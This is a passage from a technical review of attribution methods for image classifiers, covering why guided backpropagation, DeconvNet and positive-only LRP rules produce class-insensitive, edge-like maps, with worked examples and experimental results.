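The original paper also analyses Integrated Gradients for a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$, and gives the attribution as $(x_i-x'_i)\,w_i/2$. The factor of one half is a mistake. The derivative is $w_i$ everywhere on the line from the baseline to the image, so

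$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 w_i\,d\alpha=(x_i-x'_i)\,w_i$$

Adebayo and colleagues integrated $w_i\alpha$ instead of $w_i$, which halves every score. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the change in output from the baseline. With a weight of 2, an input of 3 and a baseline of 0, the output rises by 6, but the printed formula gives only 3. Their argument still holds, because halving every score doesn't change how the pixels rank or how the map looks after scaling.

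### Edges from a single random filter

The plain gradient involves no multiplication by the image, yet it can also show the outlines of objects when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a very small network. It applies one filter of 3 by 3 weights $w_{kl}$ at every position of a grey picture, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{ij}),\qquad z_{ij}=\sum_{k,l\in\{-1,0,1\}}w_{kl}\,x_{i-k,\,j-l}$$

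Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if $z_{ij}$ is positive, so that the unit is active, and 0 otherwise. Away from the border, the pixel $x_{ij}$ contributes to nine units. It reaches the unit at position $(i+k,\,j+l)$ with the weight $w_{kl}$, and its derivative passes through only if that unit is active. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k,l\in\{-1,0,1\}}w_{kl}\,a_{i+k,\,j+l}$$

For a given filter, the picture's brightness affects the gradient only by determining which of the nine units are active. There are $2^9=512$ possible patterns, so the gradient map can contain at most 512 different values away from the border. In a flat region, the nine units are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is either the sum of the weights or zero. Near an edge, some units may be active while others are not, which gives the gradient a different value.

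The same thing happens in a single row of pixels with a filter of three random weights. Let each unit add 0.9 times the pixel to its right, −0.4 times its own pixel and −0.2 times the pixel to its left. This is part of a long row in which the brightness drops from 3 to 1:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum at the unit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
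| Gradient | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Although nobody trained this filter to find edges, its gradient changes only around the drop. The gradient is 0.3 in both flat stretches, even though one is three times as bright as the other.

However, the map does not mark every edge. If the brightness rises from 1 to 3 instead, the sums next to the edge are 2.1 and 1.3, so every unit stays active and the gradient is 0.3 throughout. A filter with other weights would mark other edges, so the map does depend on the weights. One referee also pointed out that a network with a single convolutional layer combines edge detection and pooling, so the edges in its map may correctly describe what it does. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps" a similar principle applies to networks with many layers.

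Even deeper networks can pick out whole objects without training. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up the last feature maps of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and marked the above-average positions. They counted an object as found if the resulting box and the true one overlapped by at least half of their combined area. On ImageNet, the trained network found 51.9 per cent of the objects and networks with random weights found 48.2 per cent. Cao and Wu suspect that ReLUs are more likely to switch off backgrounds because backgrounds have less texture than objects.

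These figures are less impressive than they look, because many ImageNet photographs contain one large object, and a box around the whole picture is sometimes close enough to count as a success. The map used also ignores the class. When Cao and Wu instead used class activation mapping, which weights the feature maps by their importance for a class, random weights reduced the success rate from 52.9 to 33.8 per cent. So a map that covers an object is weak evidence that the network has learned to recognize it.

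### What the edge detector shows

An edge detector marks places where the brightness of an image changes sharply. The Sobel filter, for example, combines the differences between neighbouring pixels in the horizontal and vertical directions. It uses no trained network and no labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge-detector images of three photographs with attribution maps from Inception v3 and found them strikingly similar. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar by SSIM. The researchers also set everything in a photograph except its edges to zero and drew new maps. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, these looked much like the maps of the full photograph.

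The comparison shows that a map's appearance is a poor guide to whether it explains the network's answer. An edge detector can outline a bird convincingly, and someone who already knows that the network answered "bird" may read the outline as the reason.

Edge detectors can also score well when researchers compare maps with a ground-truth mask. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid T-shaped and L-shaped figures in images and tested 16 attribution methods. On smoothly varying backgrounds, a Laplace filter, another simple edge detector, beat nearly all of them in two of the four tasks. In one of these, both figures appeared in every image, and the class depended on whether they had the same sign or opposite signs. A map of edge strength can't distinguish these classes, but it still scores well because the figures have edges. In the other task, the figures stood out unusually clearly,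 which Clark and colleagues say limits how far the result applies to realistic images.

Edge filters are therefore useful controls. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) included a Sobel filter as a minimum that any attribution method should beat, and *Feature salience* (2026) uses a Laplace filter in a similar way. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023), the parameter randomization test correctly gave the Sobel filter a bad score, because the filter's output never changes with the weights.

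However, a method that depends on the network may still produce maps that resemble an edge detector's output, because image networks process edges themselves. The referees noted that the maps were only somewhat similar to the edge images and that the differences could come from the model. They asked for numerical comparisons, and the final paper includes similarity scores. But even when the score is high, we can't tell whether the edges in a map come from the picture alone or from features that the network uses.

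The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors". This description fits how their maps look but overstates the similarity in how they work. In the corrected results, guided backpropagation's map becomes distorted when the weights in the lower layers are random, whereas an edge detector's output would not change.

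## Why guided backpropagation and DeconvNet redraw the input image

Guided backpropagation's maps look like the output of an edge detector, although its rule contains no edge filter. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove that in a network with many random filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever logit it starts from. In a trained network, it returns part of the image, mainly the outlines. DeconvNet does much the same if the network has max-pooling layers, which shrink a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window.

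### Three rules at a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out what units inside a network respond to. They ran an image through the network, set every unit in a layer to zero except one, and sent that unit's value back to the pixels through the same filters in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that this is ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLU.

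Let $z$ be the sum that enters a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches it from above on the backward pass. The plain gradient passes $R$ on if $z$ is positive. DeconvNet ignores $z$ and passes $R$ on if $R$ itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, requires both to be positive. Four units cover all the combinations of signs:

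| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward sum $z$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal from above $R$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gradient passes on | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| DeconvNet passes on | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 3 is active and lowers the logit. The gradient keeps this evidence against the class, but guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both discard it. Unit 2 is inactive, so a small change in its input would not affect the logit, but DeconvNet still passes its signal back.

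Springenberg and colleagues devised guided backpropagation because their network had no max pooling. DeconvNet relies on "switches", which record where the maximum was in each pooling window, and without them its pictures of the higher layers had no recognizable structure. Guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures with or without switches. But sharpness is a poor measure of a method's quality if the sharp detail comes from the input image.

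### How random filters add up to a picture

Nie and colleagues begin with a small network: one convolutional layer with $N$ random filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer of random weights that computes the logits. Let $y$ be one patch of the image, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, and $V_i$ the weight that connects this filter's unit at that patch to the chosen logit. The patch's contribution to the map is

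$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(V_i)\,w_i\,\mathbb 1[w_i\cdot y>0]$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the filter is active on the patch and 0 otherwise. The gradient uses $h(V)=V$, and guided backpropagation uses $h(V)=\max(V,0)$. DeconvNet also uses $\max(V,0)$ but omits the indicator.

The image affects the map through the indicator, which selects the filters that are active on each patch. For example, the four two-pixel filters $(1,2)$, $(1,-2)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$ add up to zero. On the patch $(1,0)$, only the first two are active, and their sum is $(2,0)$. On the patch $(0,1)$, only the first and third are active, and their sum is $(0,4)$. The same four filters therefore produce a multiple of whichever of these two patches they are given.

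Four filters are too few for this to work in general. On the patch $(1,1)$ the sum is again $(0,4)$, which points 45 degrees away from the patch. A large number of Gaussian filters spreads evenly over all directions and removes the error. To see why, split each filter into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. Whether the filter is active doesn't depend on the second part, so its positive and negative values cancel on average. Of the first part, only the positive half of the bell curve remains. If the weights have standard deviation $\sigma$, then

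$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbb 1[w\cdot y>0]\big]=\frac{y}{\|y\|}\int_0^\infty\frac{u}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\,e^{-u^2/2\sigma^2}\,du=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

Guided backpropagation multiplies each active filter by $\max(V_i,0)$, which is never negative and also averages $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The sum of these weighted filters is therefore close to $\frac{N\sigma^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$, a rescaled copy of the patch. Another logit has different random weights $V_i$, but their positive parts have the same average, so the picture is the same.

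In the plain gradient, the $V_i$ keep their signs and average to zero, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet without pooling also gives noise, but because it adds up all the filters, active or not, and these average to zero.

The theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights with mean zero, many filters, and patches of equal length $\|y\|$, and it ignores the image's border. Equal length is the least realistic of these assumptions for a photograph, which has dark and bright areas. If patch lengths differ, the picture should still be recognizable, but the formula gives dim patches the same strength as bright ones.

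### Why the filters have to be small

The number of filters needed grows with the number of weights in each. Nie and colleagues calculate that on the order of a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. A unit in a fully connected layer acts as a filter as large as the whole image. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that filter has 150,528 weights, and no realistic layer has enough units to average out that much noise.

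Nie and colleagues checked this on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, placed two pixels apart, guided backpropagation drew a recognizable cat, while the gradient and DeconvNet gave noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three gave noise. They then shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network and raised the number of hidden units to 70,000. The resulting picture was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with only 64 filters.

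Filter size explains only part of the gap. A unit that covers the shrunken photograph has about 84 times as many weights as a 7 by 7 colour filter, so if size were the only difference, about 5,400 units should have matched the 64 filters. The overlap between patches probably accounts for much of the rest, because each pixel lies in about 12 patches and adding their contributions cancels more of the noise.

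### What max pooling does for DeconvNet

On the backward pass through a max-pooling layer, DeconvNet sends the signal only to the position that held the largest response. The largest of several responses is usually positive, so the filter there is usually active. The switches thus select active filters for DeconvNet, much as the indicator does for guided backpropagation. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to the random convolutional network, DeconvNet's map changed from noise to a recognizable cat. The other two methods' maps did not change.

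The substitution is imperfect because sometimes every response in a window is negative, and because pooling also discards positive responses that are not the largest. Nie and colleagues think this may cause the odd texture in DeconvNet's pictures. Zeiler and Fergus had already observed that a reconstruction resembles a piece of the input because the switches come from that image. But they also believed the pictures showed which parts of the image distinguish one class from another.

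### From random to trained networks

In a deeper network, the signal from all the layers above replaces $V_i$. Nie and colleagues argue that in wide random layers this signal is also roughly Gaussian with mean zero, so the same calculation applies. Their argument ignores a slight dependence between each weight and whether its unit is active, even though this dependence produces the picture in the first layer. Their conclusion still holds, because including the dependence would give more weight to filters that respond strongly to the patch, and the sum of those filters still points in the patch's direction. In a random VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both redrew the photograph in fine detail.

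No such theorem exists for trained networks, whose filters no longer point in all directions. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so a patch without an edge activates few of them and does not appear in the visualization. Later layers remove more patches, leaving a partial copy of the image that shows the object's outlines and little background.

Nie and colleagues give a weaker argument that this copy is the same for every class. They plotted the incoming weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found two very similar bell curves, and concluded that all units in that layer send back almost the same picture. However, shuffling a unit's weights would leave the curve unchanged but connect the unit to quite different features. For trained networks, the claim therefore rests on experiments.

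In one of these, they kept VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and randomized the rest. Each additional trained convolutional layer removed more background from the guided backpropagation map, up to the start of the fifth and last convolutional block. Beyond that point, trained and random weights gave almost the same map. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, while randomizing a single layer in the fifth block left it clean. This fits the corrected results of the parameter randomization test.

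### Changing the class but not the picture

To measure class-insensitivity, Nie and colleagues computed the Euclidean distance between the maps for two randomly chosen logits on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. However, a large distance alone is little evidence that the maps explain the logits, since the random network's gradient maps are only noise.

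Another way to change the class is to use an adversarial example, an image with a barely visible alteration computed to mislead the classifier. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so that the trained VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. One would expect this of methods that redraw the image, since the image had hardly changed.

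Other researchers found less difference between the methods. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, used three kinds of attack on VGG-16. The maps of clean and altered images looked the same for every existing method they compared, including guided backpropagation. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, selected different units in the last layers of AlexNet and saw little change even in the plain gradient's map. These results may be compatible with the distances that Nie and colleagues measured. If the gradient's large values fall on the same object for every class but differ between classes at individual pixels, the distance will be large even though the maps look alike. The evidence that guided backpropagation is class-insensitive is therefore stronger than the evidence that people can read the class from a gradient map.

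Gu and Tresp also dispute the claim that guided backpropagation maps contain no information about the class. They compared the maps for each pair of labels in photographs with several labelled objects. Nearly the same pixels were non-zero in both maps, but the average values differed by up to 80 per cent. One map could therefore be five times as bright as the other, although overall brightness doesn't show which pixels matter.

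Gu and Tresp's proposed correction works on individual pixels. It divides each colour channel of a map by its total, subtracts the map for a second class, and keeps the positive remainder. Unlike the original maps, the remainders changed when an attack succeeded. When Gu and Tresp disturbed the pixels that the corrected maps ranked highest in altered images, the classifier also recovered more of its accuracy than it did with the other methods. So some information about the class does reach the pixels, but revealing it requires a comparison between classes.

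### What the pictures are good for

Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for "tabby" and "panda", so it can't explain why a network predicted one over the other. The map shows the cat because the cat is in the photograph and its edges activate the filters.

The pictures can still serve their original purpose, which was to study features inside the network. Zeiler and Fergus saw little in common among the nine image patches that most strongly activated one feature map, but the DeconvNet pictures showed that the map responded to grass in the background. Pictures of the second layer also revealed artefacts from the coarse spacing of the first layer's filters. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the spacing from four pixels to two and shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, which improved the classifier's accuracy.

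This use is less reliable for units near the output. Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced the selected unit with a random positive mixture of units and got almost the same picture. They note that an image chosen because it strongly activates a unit is already evidence about that unit, before any method is applied.

They also used the maps to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 photographs, with a standard program that turns a rough map into an outline. They scored each result by the area it shared with the true object, as a percentage of the total area the two covered. With AlexNet, the plain gradient scored 57.1 per cent and their method, DeSaliNet, scored 55.6 per cent. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) identifies DeSaliNet as guided backpropagation under another name. DeconvNet scored 48.3 per cent, barely more than the 46.3 per cent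 for a fixed blob in the middle of the picture. Fewer than half of the object categories were among AlexNet's training classes, so a map can locate an object that the network was not trained to classify.

The emphasis on edges can also hide what a network uses. *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (2023) describes a network that relies on pixels far from any edge, which ordinary guided backpropagation tends to leave out. To show these pixels, the researchers modified the method to measure the effect of adding common patch patterns to the image instead of changing single pixels.

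Guided backpropagation is still used to explain individual classifications. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to the logits of a network that classifies recordings of a heart-rhythm disorder. The theory for random image filters doesn't establish how the method behaves on such a network, but drawing the map for a competing logit is a quick way to check whether the map depends on the diagnosis.

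## Why rules that pass back only positive relevance ignore the last layers

Guided backpropagation discards every negative signal as it works back to the pixels. Several other modified backpropagation methods never create negative signals, and they too give nearly the same map for every class. Sixt and colleagues traced this to how the methods chain the layers together. Each layer mixes the relevance of different units but subtracts nothing, so the relevance for "cat" and for "dog" grow more alike at every step, until they have almost the same pattern at the pixels. The last layers, where the network tells the classes apart, therefore affect only the map's overall brightness or its sign.

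### Three ways to divide relevance

The LRP rules differ in how they divide a unit's relevance among the units that feed it. Let $x_i$ be the output of unit $i$ in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to unit $j$ above, and $R_j$ the relevance of unit $j$. The product $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributes to the sum at unit $j$. The simplest rule, LRP-z, divides the relevance in proportion to these contributions:

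$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator because positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel there, which makes the shares very large. LRP-z matches gradient times input in ReLU networks, so Sixt and colleagues count it among the gradient methods.

The $z^+$ rule drops the negative contributions. With $z^+_{ij}=\max(z_{ij},0)$, it is

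$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_k z^+_{kj}}\,R_j$$

The more general αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. With $z^-_{ij}=\min(z_{ij},0)$ and $\alpha-\beta=1$,

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_k z^+_{kj}}-\beta\frac{z^-_{ij}}{\sum_k z^-_{kj}}\right)R_j$$

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the $z^+$ rule again. (Some publications reverse the sign of β and write $\alpha+\beta=1$.) Suppose that three units contribute 4, 1 and −3 to a unit whose output and relevance are both 2:

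| Rule | Unit contributing 4 | Unit contributing 1 | Unit contributing −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2 |
| $z^+$ (α = 1, β = 0) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 2, so all three rules conserve relevance. They differ in how much evidence against the class they pass back, and the $z^+$ rule passes back none.

Practitioners had a reason to prefer the positive rule (α = 1, β = 0). *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, a network much like AlexNet, but that the positive rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

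### Where the positive rule comes from

The $z^+$ rule also has a theoretical justification, Deep Taylor Decomposition. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) aims to split the network's output among its units, layer by layer, so that the total relevance stays constant and no unit receives a negative amount. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes that for ReLU networks, the result is identical to LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. Another method, Excitation Backprop, uses the same rule.

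The derivation for one active unit is short. Its output is $h=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$. Choose a "root point" $\tilde x$ at which this sum is zero. The output is then the sum of the terms $w_i(x_i-\tilde x_i)$, and each term is the relevance of one input. Many root points exist. The $z^+$ rule finds one by shrinking all the inputs with positive weights by the same fraction $t$ and leaving the others alone. The sum reaches zero when $t=h/\sum_k x_kw_k^+$, where $w_k^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The relevance of input $i$ is therefore

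$$w_i(x_i-\tilde x_i)=\frac{x_iw_i^+}{\sum_k x_kw_k^+}\,h$$

The inputs come from ReLUs and can't be negative, so this is the $z^+$ rule.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that the theory gives no reason to choose this root point. Choosing the nearest root point gives a different rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights. They also prove that if the root points don't shift when a layer's input changes slightly, the decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root point. If the root points may shift, some choice of them can justify any map.

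A deep ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, and the Taylor formula is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for 1,000 inputs to a random three-layer network. Under every rule they tried, some root points had a different gradient from the input and so lay outside its region. The ban on negative relevance is therefore a design choice, and the theory does not guarantee that the resulting map is correct.

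### How repeated mixing erases the class

For a given image, the shares at layer $l$ form a matrix $Z_l$. Column $j$ lists the fractions of unit $j$'s relevance that go to the units below. The relevance at the pixels is

$$R=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,v$$

where $v$ is zero except at the chosen class. Under the $z^+$ rule, all the entries are non-negative and each column adds up to 1.

Take a network with two units in every layer and the same matrix each time:

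$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit and the other class with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B | Difference per entry | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 90° |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | 33° |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 | 10° |
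| 4 | (0.5749, 0.4251) | (0.5668, 0.4332) | 0.0081 | 0.9° |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two classes to 0.3 of its previous size. Both classes approach $(4/7,\,3/7)$, and after four layers the two maps are indistinguishable by eye.

The last column of the table shows the geometry of the general proof. The columns of a non-negative matrix are arrows that all point into the same quadrant, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and together they span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives columns that are positive mixtures of the old ones, so they lie inside the old cone and the cone they span can't be wider.

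Sixt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the cone narrows to a single line. The product then tends to a rank-1 matrix, meaning one whose columns are all multiples of the same vector:

$$Z_1Z_2Z_3\cdots\;\to\; c\,\gamma^{T},\qquad (c\,\gamma^{T})\,v=(\gamma^{T}v)\,c$$

The bracket $\gamma^Tv$ is a single number, so for any vector $v$ from the last layers, the map is that number times the fixed pattern $c$. Software usually rescales the map before drawing it, which removes everything about the number except, at most, its sign. The pattern $c$ depends on the image and on the weights of the early layers, which explains why the maps look like sensible outlines of the object.

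The theorem requires the matrices to be non-negative and bounded, and to approach a limit as the chain gets longer. In that limit, no column may be zero and no two columns may be orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no non-zero entry in the same place, which means the two units use separate inputs. The identity matrix is an extreme case in which the relevance of the two classes in the example never mixes, so the classes stay distinct however long the chain is.

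Signed matrices behave differently. If the matrix at each layer is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

the columns still add up to 1, but the difference between the classes doubles at every layer. After one layer the two vectors are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), and after four they are (8.5, −7.5) and (−7.5, 8.5). Subtraction cancels what the classes have in common and keeps what separates them.

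This example slightly overstates the advantage of signed rules. Because the same matrix recurs, the two vectors approach exact opposites, and a map of absolute values would again look the same for both classes. Products of signed matrices can therefore also converge to rank 1, but no theorem guarantees this under such broad conditions, and only measurement can show whether it happens in a real network.

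A real network has a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the same channel counts as the layers of VGG-16. The chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns were identical up to rounding error. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

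### PatternAttribution and DeepLIFT

PatternAttribution is instead based on the idea that a layer's input may contain a signal and a disturbance, and that some weights exist only to cancel the disturbance. Suppose the first input is $s+d$, the second is $d$, and a linear model recovers the signal $s$ with the weights $w=(1,-1)$. The gradient gives both inputs equal importance in absolute value, although the second contains no signal.

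To find the direction of the signal, the method computes a pattern $a$ from the covariance matrix $C$ of the inputs and multiplies it by the weights, entry by entry, on the way back:

$$a=\frac{Cw}{w^{T}Cw},\qquad r_l=(W_l\odot A_l)^{T}r_{l+1}$$

Here $r_l$ is the relevance at layer $l$, $W_l$ holds the weights, $A_l$ holds one pattern per unit, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the example, if $s$ and $d$ are independent, the pattern is (1, 0), so all the relevance goes to the first input.

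A related method, PatternNet, passes relevance back through the patterns alone. Multiplying a vector by a covariance matrix pulls it towards the direction in which the data vary most, and repeating this step is a standard way to find that direction. The patterns of different units therefore already point in similar directions. In VGG-16, the largest singular value of almost every pattern matrix was more than six times the second largest, so one direction dominates. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the chain must converge for PatternAttribution, because that method also multiplies by the weights. Their evidence that it converges comes from measurements on a single set of patterns.

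DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference image and replaces derivatives with finite differences. In the earlier one-ReLU example, with a reference of 0, it uses the average slope between 0 and 2, so it attributes the full rise in the output to the input, as Integrated Gradients does.

It also keeps positive and negative relevance in two separate streams. At a linear layer, the positive stream is

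$$r_l^{+}=m_l^{+}\odot\left(W_l^{+T}r_{l+1}^{+}+W_l^{-T}r_{l+1}^{-}\right)$$

where $W_l^+$ and $W_l^-$ hold the positive and negative weights, and $m_l^+$ selects the units whose output is higher than for the reference. The second term explains why DeepLIFT escapes convergence. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive, so the two streams keep feeding each other, and negative numbers stay in the calculation.

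Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the exchange between the streams from DeepLIFT. In this ablated version, the positive stream passes only through positive weights, so it is a chain of non-negative matrices. The negative stream passes only through negative weights, and the same argument applies because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The ablated version did converge. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than DeepLIFT's success alone, because the two versions differ in just one term.

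### Tests on three networks

The experiments used VGG-16, ResNet-50, and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. ResNet-50 is deeper than VGG-16 and has shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. The small network classified CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. All results came from 200 validation images.

In the parameter randomization test, one group of methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even when some convolutional layers of VGG-16 were randomized, while the maps of the other methods changed. The methods split into the same two groups on ResNet-50.

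A simpler test leaves the network unchanged and compares the map for the correct class with the map for a random logit. The converging methods again scored an SSIM very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the $z^+$ rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each scaled from 0 to 1, differed by only 0.000371 in L1 norm, which is based on absolute differences.

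Sixt and colleagues also introduced a measure that requires no comparison of pictures, cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two vectors of random numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, passed both back by the method's rule, and measured at each earlier layer how well the results $a$ and $b$ lined up:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The similarity between two long random vectors starts near 0 and, if the chain has rank 1, ends at exactly 1 or −1. The researchers used five random vectors per image and, in convolutional layers, computed the similarity separately at each position.

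| Method | Convergence |
|---|---|
| LRP-z, DeepLIFT | Does not converge |
| $z^+$ rule, PatternNet, ablated DeepLIFT | Above 0.99, fastest |
| PatternAttribution | Above 0.99, slower but still exponential |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Above 0.99 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Less strong on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |

The α = 5 setting shows that a few negative entries are enough only if they are large, and the maps then become rather noisy. Depth hardly matters for the $z^+$ rule, whose median similarity was already above 0.999999 on the six-layer network.

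Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had noticed the problem earlier, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. Using the $z^+$ rule above the first layer, they drew LRP maps on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet for the three most likely classes and for ten others picked at random from the top hundred. The maps were almost identical across classes. They attributed this to the ReLUs and the max-pooling switches, because the same units are active whichever class is being explained, so the relevance always reaches the same pixels.

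Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and their results support them. LRP-z uses the same active units and switches, yet its maps change with the logit. The pattern of active units limits where relevance can go but doesn't determine how much goes to each place.

Few people noticed this problem because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, it is easy to blame the network for a strange map when there is no correct map to compare it with. The usual test photographs also tend to show one object, so a method that highlights that object for every class looks right when people check only the object's own class.

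### Signed relevance in the last layers

One remedy is to use different rules in different layers. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer et al., 2019) describes a composite that had become common, with LRP-z or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers below. Some versions add a "flat" rule near the input, which spreads each unit's relevance evenly over its input patch.

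They show the effect on a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. With the $z^+$ rule throughout VGG-16, the maps for both classes mark the same areas. The same happens with guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution. The composite maps separate the two animals. LRP-z alone avoids convergence, but its maps were so noisy that they hardly separated the animals to the eye.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of a map's positive relevance lies inside a box around the object. They first found that covering the objects lowered the logit more than covering the backgrounds did, so the networks relied mainly on the objects.

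| Share of positive relevance inside the box | Pascal VOC (often several objects) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite LRP | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| $z^+$ rule throughout | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Even map | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On ImageNet, the composite made almost no difference when averaged over all images, though it did help for small objects. It also helped on Pascal VOC, where a map that does not depend on the class puts relevance on the wrong objects. These results would be expected if the $z^+$ rule finds objects in general and the composite can distinguish between them.

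However, the composite restores only part of the missing information. Sixt and colleagues found that convergence starts again as soon as the relevance enters the convolutional layers. The fully connected layers can make one region of the map brighter than another, but they can't change the detail within a region. Sixt and Landgraf describe the result as a fixed map that the upper layers rescale on a coarse grid, for instance 8 by 8 if the last convolutional layer has that many positions. Guided Grad-CAM has a similar structure. On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent even the global convergence, because the last convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 positions and a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix them all.

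A composite map may therefore distinguish between two animals on a network like VGG-16. Details in the map such as whiskers and fur are weaker evidence, because the later convolutional layers have little influence on which details appear.

### Subtracting the map for another class

Gu and colleagues proposed to remove what the maps for different classes have in common. Contrastive LRP computes a map $R$ for the chosen class and another, $R_{\text{dual}}$, for its opposite, and keeps the positive part of the difference:

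$$R_{\text{CLRP}}=\max(0,\;R-R_{\text{dual}})$$

The opposite of "zebra" is either all the other classes, with the "zebra" score divided evenly among them, or a made-up class whose last-layer weights are the "zebra" weights with their signs reversed.

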